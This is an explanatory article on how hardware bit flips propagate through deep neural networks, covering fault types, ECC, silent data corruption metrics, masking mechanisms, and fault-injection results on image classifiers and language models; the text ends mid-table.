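# Error resilience of deep neural networks and the critical neurons that carry hardware faults to the output

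## What a hardware fault is and how it enters a neural network

Error resilience is a neural network's ability to give the right output even when the hardware running it has corrupted one of the numbers inside it. The subject belongs partly to computer engineering, which deals with faults caused by cosmic rays and ageing transistors, and partly to machine learning, because the harm a wrong number does depends on what the network computes from it.

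Self-driving cars are the standard example. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated faults in image-recognition hardware and found many cases where a fault made the network misclassify a truck. In their illustration, the network mistakes the truck for a bird, and the car may not brake. They measured failure rates against ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, under which the whole chip should have fewer than 10 failures per billion hours of operation (10 FIT).

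### From input to answer

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. A toy network with two inputs and two possible answers is enough to show where each number goes.

Suppose the inputs, two measurements from a picture, are 1.0 and 0.5. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, a number learned in training, and adds up the products. This is the multiply-and-accumulate operation, or MAC, and it makes up most of the computing in a network. Neuron A has the weights 0.8 and −0.4, so its sum is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Neuron B has the weights −0.5 and 0.2, so its sum is −0.4. Each sum then goes through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, A passes on 0.6 and B passes on 0. Fault studies often use "neuron" to mean this output number, the activation, rather than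 the unit that computed it.

The next layer takes the activations as its inputs. With weights of 1.5 and 0.3, the score for "truck" is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.9. With weights of 0.5 and 1.0, the score for "bird" is 0.3. The network outputs the label with the higher score, truck. Many networks add a last step, softmax, which converts the scores into confidences that add up to one, here about 65% for truck and 35% for bird.

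If a fault changes B's activation from 0 to 0.5, the truck and bird scores become 1.05 and 0.8, and the answer is still truck, at 56% confidence. If the fault changes the activation to 2, the scores become 1.5 and 2.3, and the answer changes to bird.

Real networks are far larger, and their designs affect how faults spread. A convolutional network, which many image studies use, applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so a fault in one weight can affect many sums. A language model scores tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of classes. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again, so one wrong token can alter everything after it.

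### Where a fault can strike

Chips built for this work, called accelerators, share a general design, which Li and colleagues describe. Main memory (DRAM) holds the weights and inputs. A global buffer on the chip loads the data needed for the next computations and feeds it to an array of processing engines. Each engine has a multiplier, an adder, its own small buffers, and latches, which are tiny cells that hold a value between one step of the arithmetic and the next. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run many large models, have a similar hierarchy of main memory, caches, registers and arithmetic units.

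How far a wrong number first spreads depends on where the fault strikes. The chip reads a latch once before the next value overwrites it. A buffer holds a value so that the chip can use it many times without fetching it again, so a corrupted value there can enter many sums in a short time. The spread also varies among buffers. In Eyeriss, the accelerator that Li and colleagues used as their case study, a wrong number in an engine's image register affects a single row of values, and a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition.

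A wrong weight in main memory affects the most results, because every run of the network uses it until something rewrites it. In the toy network, a latch fault during A's first multiplication affects one picture, while a fault in the stored 0.8 affects A's sum for every picture from then on. For this reason, researchers usually distinguish computation faults, which corrupt an activation during one pass, from memory faults, which corrupt a stored value, usually a weight.

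Some activations are stored and reused, so a flipped bit in them behaves like a memory fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied this in the key–value cache of a language model. The cache stores intermediate results so that the server doesn't have to compute them again. When many users' requests begin with the same standing instructions, the server computes the results for that part once and every request reads the same physical copy. In the conference version of the paper, the effect of a flipped bit in this copy had not faded after 100 requests.

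### How long a fault lasts

Transient faults are temporary. They usually occur when a neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, releases charge in the silicon that flips the state of a circuit without damaging it, causing a soft error (*ITHICA*, 2026). Permanent faults persist and come from manufacturing defects, wear or design mistakes. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) simulates a permanent fault as a bit stuck at 0 or 1, and a transient fault as a bit flip that typically lasts one clock cycle. Intermittent faults recur unpredictably, often when the chip is under stress. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes them to latent defects, ageing and aggressive voltage and frequency settings, and *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) also lists temperature as a cause.

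A fault and the error it causes can last for different lengths of time. A particle that flips a bit in a stored weight acts only for an instant and does not damage the memory cell, but the weight stays wrong until it is reloaded. A bit stuck at 1 in an adder may be a permanent fault, but it causes no error when that bit should be 1 anyway.

Many experiments simplify a fault to one flipped bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-centre GPU and found that single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions.

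### What error-correcting codes cover

A standard defence against memory faults is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The common variety, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit in a protected word and detects two. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's workstation cards use 2 bytes of code for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25% extra memory. If three or more bits flip in one word, the code can "correct" the wrong bit, and the program receives a bad number without warning.

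ECC can detect two flipped bits but cannot correct them, so it reports an error. It therefore removes many silent errors but replaces some of them with visible failures. According to NVIDIA's *Error Containment*, an error of this kind affects only the application that encounters it on the company's data-centre GPUs since the Ampere generation, whereas on earlier chips such as Volta it affected everything running at the time.

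The check bits cannot catch a number that was already wrong when it reached memory. NVIDIA's Volta chips have SECDED on the registers and both levels of cache, according to a whitepaper passage in the developer-forum thread *ECC on Jetson platforms*. But Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, point out that the accumulators in a GPU's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, have neither ECC nor parity (a simpler check). A particle strike there produces a well-formed but wrong integer, which the chip then writes into protected memory without detecting the error.

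Small buffers are also hard to protect because the chip reads them in small pieces, and Li and colleagues warn that ECC on them may add a lot of overhead. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that some cloud providers leave ECC off by default because it takes up memory and slows the machine. Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues found clustered multi-bit errors in HBM2, a stacked type of GPU memory. They proposed codes that would lower the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude relative to SECDED, with no additional check bits.

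An experiment that flips a single bit in a stored weight represents a machine without working ECC, since ECC would ordinarily correct the flip. For this reason, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of language models, also tested two flips in the same weight. This is closer to what could affect a machine with ECC, but SECDED would normally detect two flips in one word, so it takes three or more to go undetected.

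### What a flipped bit changes

The same flipped bit means different things in different number formats. Floating point works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign *s*, a group of bits gives the exponent *e*, which sets the scale, and the rest, the mantissa *m*, give the digits:

value = (−1)^*s* × 1.*m* × 2^(*e* − constant)

Flipping the sign bit turns 0.6 into −0.6, while flipping the highest mantissa bit turns 0.6 into 0.85. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a power of two, which can be as large as 2^128 in formats with eight exponent bits.

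Each bit of a fixed-point number, which has no exponent, represents a set amount, and a flip adds or subtracts that amount. The top integer bit represents 16 in a format with five integer bits and 1,048,576 in one with twenty-one. Integers work the same way but have no fractional part. Quantized language models use 8-bit integers to save memory, but the hardware adds up their products in 32-bit accumulators, whose high bits represent amounts far larger than the largest 8-bit integer.

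| Format | Layout |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit floating point) | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 mantissa |
| FP16 (16-bit floating point) | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa |
| BF16 (16-bit floating point) | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa |
| 32-bit fixed point, narrow range | 1 sign, 5 integer, 26 fraction |
| 32-bit fixed point, wide range | 1 sign, 21 integer, 10 fraction |
| INT8, INT32 | whole numbers of 8 or 32 bits |

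### What counts as a wrong output

*PHOENIX* (2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes once an error has entered a program. The output may still be correct, in which case the fault is masked. It may be wrong with no warning, which is silent data corruption (SDC). Or the program may crash or hang. Tung and colleagues count a run as hung once it takes more than twice its normal time. Engineers often use another label, detected unrecoverable error, when the hardware detects an error but cannot repair it.

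The line between masked and silently corrupted depends on what the experimenter accepts as a correct output, and studies disagree about that. For ordinary software the usual test compares the output bit by bit with that of a fault-free run. Li and colleagues thought this misleading for a classifier, whose output is a ranked list, and used four tests instead:

- SDC-1: the top class differs from the fault-free one.
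- SDC-5: the new top class was not among the fault-free top five.
- SDC-10% and SDC-20%: the confidence in the top class moves by more than 10% or 20% of its fault-free value.

In the toy network, the error that left "truck" on top lowered its confidence from 65% to 56%, a relative drop of about 13%. This error counts as a corruption under SDC-10% but as masked under SDC-1 and SDC-20%. On networks with 1,000 classes, the choice of test hardly mattered, because a fault that changed the top class usually changed the rest of the output too. On ConvNet, a small network with ten classes, the four tests gave quite different figures.

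All four use the fault-free output as their reference, even when that output is wrong. A fault that corrects a wrong answer therefore counts as SDC-1. The same fault raises accuracy, the share of answers that match the truth, so it offsets harmful faults in the total.

The choice of SDC definition affects results much more for language models. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any token that differs from the fault-free text as SDC. Napolean and colleagues applied several tests to the same flips. They gave 60 medical exam questions to OpenBioLLM, a model with eight billion parameters, and kept the 43 that it answered correctly. They ran two trials per question, each time flipping one of the eight highest bits of a 32-bit accumulator. The chosen answer became wrong in five of the 86 trials (5.8%), and accuracy fell by 3.3%. The generated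 text differed somewhere in 84.9% of trials. The share of errors reported as masked could therefore be 94% if only wrong answers count, or 15% if any change in the text counts.

The stricter test also counts changes that were not caused by a fault. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, Yamamoto and Matsuura found that one flipped bit changed 13% of the correct responses, but grouping the requests differently on the server changed 11% and made none wrong. The share of changed responses that are wrong also varies by task. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, a flip changed 64% of the correct responses and made 3.8% wrong. On a large set of trivia questions, it changed only about 0.5%, but more than half of those changes made the answer wrong, presumably because a two-word answer can rarely change and still be right.

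Whatever the test, an SDC probability is conditional: it is the chance of a bad output given that a fault has already reached something the program uses. For a failure rate in operation, Li and colleagues multiply it by the raw fault rate and by the size of each component, and add up the results:

FIT = Σ (raw rate × component size × SDC probability)

They estimate a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for 16-nanometre chips. If 1% of faults end in SDC, a one-megabit buffer would contribute about 0.2 FIT, and a buffer a hundred times larger would contribute about 20 FIT, twice the allowance for the whole chip.

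### Two claims about resilience

*Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, makes two claims that recur throughout the field. The first is that neural networks naturally tolerate most corrupted values, mainly because activation functions, pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood) and ranked outputs are insensitive to small variations. The second is that only a fraction of the neurons cause severe errors when they compute incorrectly. The survey calls these "sensitivity neurons", but they are more commonly called critical neurons.

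Numerical estimates support the first claim, at least for images. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, gathers estimates from several studies, all below 2%, and calls convolutional networks "naturally highly resilient". It also stresses that a single transient fault can cause a safety violation, and acknowledges that the studies used different fault models and number formats.

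A low average rate of harmful faults does not show that a few critical neurons cause the harm. Suppose that one random fault in 200 changes the output. Every neuron could carry the same 1-in-200 risk, or faults in one neuron out of 200 could always change the output while faults in the others never do. The risk might also depend on which bit is faulty. If the same few high-order bits cause most of the harm in every neuron, protecting only selected neurons will leave most of it in place. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring each neuron's risk separately, with faults at the same bit position.

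## Why an error is masked or changes the output

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) point out in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* that faults in a neural network usually appear as wrong numbers in an otherwise unchanged calculation, and that even a broken connection between two neurons amounts to passing on a zero. They seldom send the computation down the wrong branch, as faults in ordinary software often do. Whether the answer changes therefore depends on how large the error is and how much of it reaches the final scores.

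### The size of the error

In 16-bit floating point (FP16), the number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which is binary for 14. The format subtracts 15 from this, so the value is 2^−1. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 14 into 30, and the number becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead changes 0.5 by about 0.0005.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 (FP16) | Direction | New value | Error |
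|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Exponent, highest | 0 to 1 | 32,768 | +32,767.5 |
| Exponent, second | 1 to 0 | 0.002 | −0.498 |
| Exponent, third | 1 to 0 | 0.031 | −0.469 |
| Exponent, fourth | 1 to 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Exponent, lowest | 0 to 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Mantissa, highest | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Mantissa, lowest | 0 to 1 | 0.5005 | +0.0005 |

Fifteen of the sixteen possible flips change the number by 1 or less.

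Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 makes a number smaller, so the error can't be larger than the number itself. Flipping one from 0 to 1 multiplies the number, in FP16 by 2 for the lowest exponent bit and by 65,536 for the highest. In simulations by Li and colleagues, 0-to-1 flips in the high exponent bits were more harmful than 1-to-0 flips, which they attributed to correct values clustering around zero. Every FP16 number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so in most small activations that bit can only flip from 0 to 1.

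The effect of a bit flip also depends on the starting value. In FP16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.001 into about 66, and turns a number between 1 and 2 into infinity or "not a number" because FP16 reserves the largest exponent for those. An activation of exactly zero, which is common after ReLU, becomes 2 at most after any single bit flip. The same limit applies to zero in 32-bit floating point, but flipping the highest exponent bit there turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

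### The condition for a wrong answer

Suppose the network correctly ranks "truck" first and "bird" second. The margin is the difference between their scores. Let *g*_truck and *g*_bird be the sensitivities of the two scores to one neuron, meaning how much each score rises when that neuron's activation rises by 1. If the network is locally linear, so that these rates hold over the whole range of the error, an error *d* in the neuron raises the bird score by *d* × *g*_bird and the truck score by *d* × *g*_truck. Bird overtakes truck only if

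*d* × (*g*_bird − *g*_truck) > margin

With a margin of 1.5 and a sensitivity difference of 0.03, the error must exceed 1.5 / 0.03 = 50 to change the answer. Of the sixteen possible single-bit flips in the FP16 value 0.5, fifteen produce errors far too small to do this. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the bird score by 983 relative to the truck score and changes the answer. If the sensitivity difference is only 0.00001, the threshold is 150,000, and the same flip raises the bird score by only about 0.33, so the answer stays the same. No finite value in this neuron could change the answer in that case, because the largest FP16 number is 65,504.

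Whether an error changes the output depends on its direction as well as its size. In the toy network from the previous section, truck leads bird by 0.6. Each unit of activation in neuron B adds 0.3 to truck and 1.0 to bird, so bird overtakes truck once B's activation exceeds 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. This agrees with the earlier result, in which truck stayed ahead when B's activation was 0.5 but not when it was 2. Each unit in neuron A adds 1.5 to truck and 0.5 to bird, so an upward error in A, however large, only increases truck's lead. An upward flip is therefore harmful in B but not in A, even though B was at zero and A supplied the whole of the correct answer.

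With 1,000 classes, the output changes once any of the other 999 scores exceeds the score of the original top class, so the smallest error that lets one of them do so sets the threshold. The margin and the sensitivities also differ between images. A bit flip that has no effect on the output for a clear photograph of a truck may change it for a blurred one, so a neuron can be called critical only on average over many inputs.

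A network that outputs a quantity has no margin to absorb an error. Chen and colleagues describe a car-steering network in which one transient fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. A smaller error would have changed the angle by less, and someone has to decide how many degrees of deviation are acceptable.

The condition is least reliable for the largest errors, because sensitivity is a slope measured at the fault-free value and an error of 32,767 moves the neuron far from that value. For example, a faulty neuron might feed, through a weight of 0.1, a ReLU neuron whose sum is −0.4. The ReLU neuron outputs zero and still does after a slight change in its input, so its measured sensitivity is zero and the condition predicts masking for any error. That prediction is correct for errors up to 4, but the exponent flip raises the sum to about 3,276, and ReLU passes all of it on.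 For functions that level off, the condition instead overstates the effect of a huge error, since a sigmoid, for instance, never outputs more than 1. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) also warn, in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, that approximations of this type (Taylor expansions) can fail for ReLU. For large errors, the safe method is to put the wrong value into the network and run it.

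### What shrinks or blocks an error

ReLU limits downward errors because it turns every negative sum into 0. If a fault changes a sum from 0.5 to −32,768, ReLU outputs 0 instead of 0.5, so the error shrinks to 0.5. ReLU doesn't reduce an upward error in the same sum.

Max pooling forwards only the largest value in each group, so it can mask errors in the others. In a group of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, an error in one of the smaller values has no effect as long as that value stays below 0.9. If an error changes the 0.2 to 32,768, pooling forwards 32,768 instead of 0.9.

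Li and colleagues measured fault masking in AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, by comparing activations bit by bit at the end of the network. On average, ReLU or pooling masked 84.36% of the faults before they reached the last layer, and only 5.5% of the faults that reached it changed the final ranking.

That count includes many small errors, and pooling helps less against large ones. In *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019) found that neurons were more sensitive to errors when the next layer used max pooling. They suspect that max pooling discards information about the image but passes on the critical errors, because those mostly turn a low activation into a high one.

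Normalisation layers reduce large errors. AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet use local response normalisation after each of their first two convolutional layers. It divides each value by a number that grows with the size of that value and its neighbours, so a huge value comes out much smaller, although its correct neighbours also shrink. Li and colleagues injected faults in the first layer and measured the distance between the faulty and fault-free activations at each later layer. The distance dropped sharply after normalisation in AlexNet and CaffeNet, and stayed roughly flat in two networks without such layers.

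Small outgoing weights also shrink an error, because an error *d* that passes through a weight *w* enters the next sum as *d* × *w*. In Chen and colleagues' diagram of a small network, one corrupted neuron feeds several neurons in the next layer. The ones connected by small weights barely change, but the larger weights pass on enough of the error to raise the wrong label's score above the right one's. Rounding removes some of the smallest errors. FP16 numbers just below 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so adding an error of 0.0005 to a sum of that size usually doesn't change the result.

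### What spreads or enlarges an error

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, so one wrong activation enters all the sums. In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, it typically enters nine sums in each output map. The sensitivities include this fan-out because they add up the effects along every path from the neuron to the score. Some paths shift the score toward bird and others toward truck, so part of the error cancels.

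The number of corrupted values is a poor guide to whether the output will change. In AlexNet, Li and colleagues measured an error propagation rate of 19.38% for faults in the first layer and 1.63% for faults in the fifth. Yet faults in the first two layers were very unlikely to change the output, because normalisation shrank the corrupted values. Li and colleagues concluded that the size of the corrupted values matters more than their number.

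Reuse spreads an error in another way. If a stored weight is wrong by δ, every sum *i* that uses it shifts by δ times the input *x_i* that the weight multiplies. With the sensitivities now measured for each sum, the shift of bird against truck is

δ × Σ *x_i* × (*g*_bird,*i* − *g*_truck,*i*)

The terms may cancel or add up, but a convolutional layer has so many of them that even a modest error in a weight can change the output.

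Many modern networks also have residual connections, which carry the input *x* of a block of layers *F* around the block and add it to the block's output, giving *x* + *F*(*x*). If *F* fails and outputs zero, the network still has *x*. But if the fault is in *x*, the connection carries the error around *F*, where it might have been masked, and adds it to the output at full size. Schorn and colleagues also point out that if the same small share of values is wrong in each of the two inputs to an addition, but in different places, the share of wrong values doubles in the sum. Placing the two sets of values side by side (concatenation) avoids this.

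Errors near the output pass through fewer operations that could mask them. Li and colleagues found higher SDC probabilities in the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet, where an error acts almost directly on the output ranking. The normal range of values also narrows toward the output. In AlexNet it runs from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from about −6 to 16 in the last, so an error of 100 can stay within the normal range in the first layer but falls far outside it in the last.

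### Larger errors tend to do more harm

Chen and colleagues draw on their earlier work to argue that most operations in a network are monotonic, meaning that as the input increases, the output moves in only one direction or stays the same. Multiplication by a weight, convolution, ReLU and softmax all behave this way. If two faults shift the same value in the same direction, the one that causes the larger error before any of these operations will cause an error at least as large as the other's after it. By this argument, critical faults should cluster in the high-order bits. The same argument is the basis for range restriction, which cuts values back to a normal range.

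The rule is only an approximation for a whole network, because weights with opposite signs can make the combined effect of an error non-monotone even when each operation is monotone. Suppose a faulty neuron feeds two ReLU neurons. One adds the full error to bird's score. The other stays at zero until the error exceeds 10, and then subtracts twice the excess. If bird starts 1.5 behind, an error of 10 puts it ahead by 8.5, but an error of 30 leaves it 11.5 behind.

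Li and colleagues' measurements fit the rule fairly well. In AlexNet with FP16 numbers, 80% of the corrupted values that changed the answer lay outside the layer's fault-free range, compared with only 9.67% of those that did no harm. The small ConvNet was an exception, because even a small error could change its ranking.

### How many lost neurons a network can tolerate

The margin condition deals with a single faulty neuron. More theoretical research examines how many simultaneous neuron failures a network can tolerate. Much of it concerns neuromorphic chips, on which each neuron is a separate physical component that can stop working. Testing every combination of failures is infeasible. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways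 to choose the 50, and each would need testing on every possible input.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had already proved a worst-case bound that needs no testing at all. It assumes a feed-forward network, in which values only move towards the output, and a crashed neuron sends zero from then on. The activation function must be bounded, with a steepest slope of *K*. The largest error that crashes can cause at the output is then at most

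Erf = Σ_*l* [ *C_l* × *f_l* × *K*^(*L* − *l*) × *w*_(*L*+1) × Π_(*l′* > *l*) (*N_l′* − *f_l′*) × *w_l′* ]

The network has *L* layers, and layer *l* has *N_l* neurons, of which *f_l* have crashed. *C_l* is the largest value a neuron in the layer can output (1 for a sigmoid), and *w_l* is the largest absolute value of any weight leading into the layer. The product covers the layers between the crash and the output.

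The formula tracks the error from crashed neurons through the later layers. Each crash removes at most *C_l*. In every later layer, the missing amount passes through a weight of at most *w*, reaches all the surviving neurons, and is multiplied by at most the slope *K*. The network tolerates the crashes as long as Erf is smaller than ε − ε′, where ε is the error the task allows and ε′ is the network's normal error.

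For a single layer with sigmoid neurons, the bound is *f* × *w*. If no output weight exceeds 0.01 and the network can tolerate 0.1 more error, it can lose any set of up to nine neurons. The bound becomes much weaker with depth because each further layer multiplies it by roughly *K* × *N* × *w*. With a slope of 1, 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.05, that factor is 5. Over ten layers it compounds to almost ten million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

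El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) consider the worst case too pessimistic for practice. They replace the largest weights with average ones and extend the formula to ReLU, and their experiments include networks that recognise handwritten digits. Networks with small, evenly distributed weights turned out to be the robust ones. They also point out that a network with no spare neurons tolerates no failures, because a neuron whose loss makes no difference could have been left out.

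Hardware faults are random, so the worst combination is also an unlikely one. In the 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues let each neuron crash independently with a small probability *p*, and ask how likely it is that the network's loss (its score for wrongness) rises by more than a set amount. Even estimating the average error within a constant factor is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network. They get around this by assuming that *p* is at most about 1 in 1,000, that each layer has at least 100 or so neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute similar things. The variance of the output error is then approximately

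*p* × Σ *s_i*²

where *s_i* is the change in the output when neuron *i* crashes, as estimated from the slope.

Two extreme networks show why the squares matter. In one, the output is the average of *n* neurons that all have the value 1. Each *s_i* is 1/*n* in size, so the variance is *p*/*n*, which falls as the network gets wider. In the other, the output copies a single neuron, so the variance is about *p* however many neurons there are. If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, both networks lose 0.001 of their output on average. The averaging network's loss typically differs from that average by only about 0.001, while the copying network loses its entire output one time in 1,000 and nothing the rest of the time.

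Networks can also be designed to tolerate faults. In *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues design one using error-correcting codes modelled on grid cells in the mammalian cortex. It computes reliably as long as each neuron's faultiness stays below a sharp threshold. *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024) works out when learning remains possible under random or adversarial faults, and its case study is feed-forward networks with parts deleted. Neither result implies that an ordinary trained network has this protection.

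### Does spare capacity explain the resilience?

Networks are often said to be resilient because they have more neurons than they need. This largely explains why they tolerate lost neurons. If a neuron that contributes 0.5 to the next layer is replaced with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weight, the fault-free result stays the same, but losing one copy removes 0.005 instead of 0.5. The redundancy also protects against exponent bits flipping from 1 to 0, because such a flip can remove at most the neuron's own contribution.

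Spare neurons offer much less protection against one huge value. In the earlier example, with a margin of 1.5 and a sensitivity difference of 0.03, the exponent flip shifted the scores by 983. With 100 copies of the neuron, each has a sensitivity difference of 0.0003, and a flip in any one of them still shifts the scores by about 9.8, which is enough to change the answer. Duplication therefore increases the risk in this example, because the flip can happen in 100 places instead of one. The risk keeps growing until there are 656 copies, when the shift falls below the margin. In 32-bit floating point, this would take more than 10^36 copies.

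Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, observed that in analogue hardware a hidden neuron stuck at a power supply voltage can cause a much larger error than one that drops to zero. Their remedy was to add many more hidden neurons and limit each one's maximum contribution to a small fraction of the output. The extra neurons help in this design because none of them can produce a huge value.

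A sigmoid or tanh function limits the effect of errors in its input sum because its output stays within a fixed range. ReLU's output has no upper limit. None of these functions helps if the bit flips afterwards, in the stored activation.

Fixed-point formats also limit the size of an error, which may be why Schorn and colleagues found the number of neurons in a layer to be a useful predictor of its sensitivity. Their method divides responsibility for the output among the neurons of each layer. The shares add up to one, so the average share in a layer of *n* neurons is 1/*n*. From this average, they built a sensitivity index using only the network's layout, with adjustments for pooling and addition. The index correlated strongly with the results of injecting bit flips into networks they had converted to fixed point.

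Whether an error is masked also depends on how a system combines the outputs of its redundant parts. If four copies of a network output 0.5 and a fifth outputs 32,768, their mean is about 6,554, but their median is still 0.5. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the median in their fault-tolerant design because averaging would require exponentially more copies.

Even a fault that only removes values can exceed what the network's spare capacity covers. Some accelerators have a bypass that replaces the output of a broken processing engine with zero, so the value is missing rather than arbitrarily wrong. Liu and colleagues report that zeros usually do less damage than random values but can still reduce accuracy substantially, and that designers have had to retrain the network around the missing parts.

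## Random faults injected into image classifiers

The simplest way to measure masking is to inject errors at random and count how many change the answer. The experimenter flips a randomly chosen bit while the network processes an image, then compares the output with that of a fault-free run. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of changed answers estimates the SDC probability. In 2017, Li and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind on modern networks.

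### The 2017 experiment

Li and colleagues tested four image classifiers then in common use. ConvNet has five layers and sorts small pictures into ten classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet have eight layers and NiN has twelve, and all three choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers did not have the accelerators' circuit designs, so they modified a software simulator and matched each line of its code to the hardware component that would do that work. They flipped one bit in each run and made 3,000 runs for every latch and every type of buffer. They left out faults in the control logic, main memory and host processor.

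They used six number formats. Three were floating point, with 64, 32 and 16 bits. The other three were fixed point: a 32-bit format with a wide range (21 integer bits), a 32-bit format with a narrow range (5 integer bits), and a 16-bit format with 5 integer bits. Most of their results use SDC-1, a measure in which a fault is harmful if it changes the top class.

### Number format and bit position

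In AlexNet, 0.38% of latch faults changed the top class with 32-bit floating point, compared with 7.19% with wide fixed point. With narrow fixed point, the rate was about 0.03%, 240 times lower than with wide fixed point.

The results for individual bits explain the difference. In NiN with floating point, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer. With fixed point, only the integer bits were vulnerable, to a degree that depended on their place value. Bit 30, counting from zero, is the top integer bit. It is worth about a million in the wide format and 16 in the narrow one, while CaffeNet's fault-free activations never exceed about 870 in magnitude. Flipping bit 30 of a CaffeNet value changed the answer 26.65% of the time in the wide format and 0.22% in the narrow one.

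In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues give the difference between the 32-bit formats as 260-fold and describe both as floating point, one with 21 exponent bits and the other with 5. The description appears to be a mistake, because the bit counts match the fixed-point formats of 2017 and the retrospective's own list of formats labels them fixed point. The result therefore shows the effect of extra integer bits, not extra exponent bits. The difference between 240 and 260 matters little, because a rate of 0.03% means about one harmful fault in 3,000 injections, and a few more or fewer harmful faults would change the ratio considerably.

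The retrospective also concludes that SDC rates vary more with the number format than with the network, which is true of the three ImageNet networks but not of ConvNet. For faults in the arithmetic latches, the 2017 paper reports failure rates for AlexNet of 0.42 FIT in the wide format and 0.002 in the narrow one, compared with 2.45 and 1.73 for ConvNet. The format therefore hardly matters for ConvNet, and in the narrow format ConvNet fails several hundred times as often as AlexNet. One likely reason is that ConvNet's values are small. In its first layer they stay within about 1.5 of zero, so even an error of 16 puts a value far outside the normal range.

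Li and colleagues recommend a format with just enough range and precision for the network. Their fixed-point formats replace any value beyond the limit with the limit itself. The format with 5 integer bits has a limit of about 32, but AlexNet's first layer produces values up to 663 in normal operation, so this format must clip some correct values as well as faulty ones. SDC-1 compares a faulty run with a fault-free one, so it does not measure whether this clipping makes the network less accurate.

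Bit position also matters in newer networks. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports a test on the image generator SD3.5-Medium in which each stored number had a 1% chance of a random bit flip. Image similarity was measured by PSNR, a logarithmic score that is higher for closer matches. It was near 27 dB when the flips were in the lowest mantissa bits and below 10 dB when they were in the sign and exponent bits.

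### How often large errors are harmless

The previous section reported that 80% of the harmful corrupted values in AlexNet lay outside the normal range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues also claim that more than 80% of errors causing a large deviation change the answer, and that only 2% of such errors are benign. The retrospective repeats both claims.

These claims are hard to reconcile. An error either changes the top class or it doesn't, so if 2% of large errors are benign, 98% are harmful, and "more than 80%" would be an odd way to report that. The claims also conflict with the low overall SDC probability, which the retrospective gives as 0.32% for AlexNet in 16-bit floating point. At that rate, 320 of 100,000 faults would change the top class and 99,680 would not. If 80% of the harmful faults and 9.67% of the benign ones push a value out of range, there would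 be 256 harmful and about 9,640 benign out-of-range errors, so about 97% of out-of-range errors would be benign.

The calculation is rough because Li and colleagues sampled corrupted activations, and one fault can corrupt many activations. Still, the most likely explanation is that about 80% of harmful errors and about 2% of harmless errors are large, not the other way around. Out-of-range values would then be a good place to look for harmful faults, but most such values would do no harm.

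### Layer position and normalisation

The retrospective also finds that faults in later layers are more likely to change the output. In the 2017 data, this pattern comes from AlexNet and CaffeNet. Both use normalisation to shrink errors early on and end in fully connected layers, which mask fewer errors. NiN has neither normalisation nor fully connected layers, and its SDC probability was roughly flat across all twelve layers. ConvNet's was flat across its three convolutional layers and higher in its two fully connected ones. A layer's function and the layers after it therefore seem to matter more than its depth.

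Not every kind of normalisation gives this protection. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) found that batch normalisation, a widely used method, did not prevent the huge values that bit flips in weights can cause.

### Estimates from several studies

The retrospective collects SDC probabilities from the 2017 experiment and later work:

| Network and task | Number format | Fault location | SDC probability per fault |
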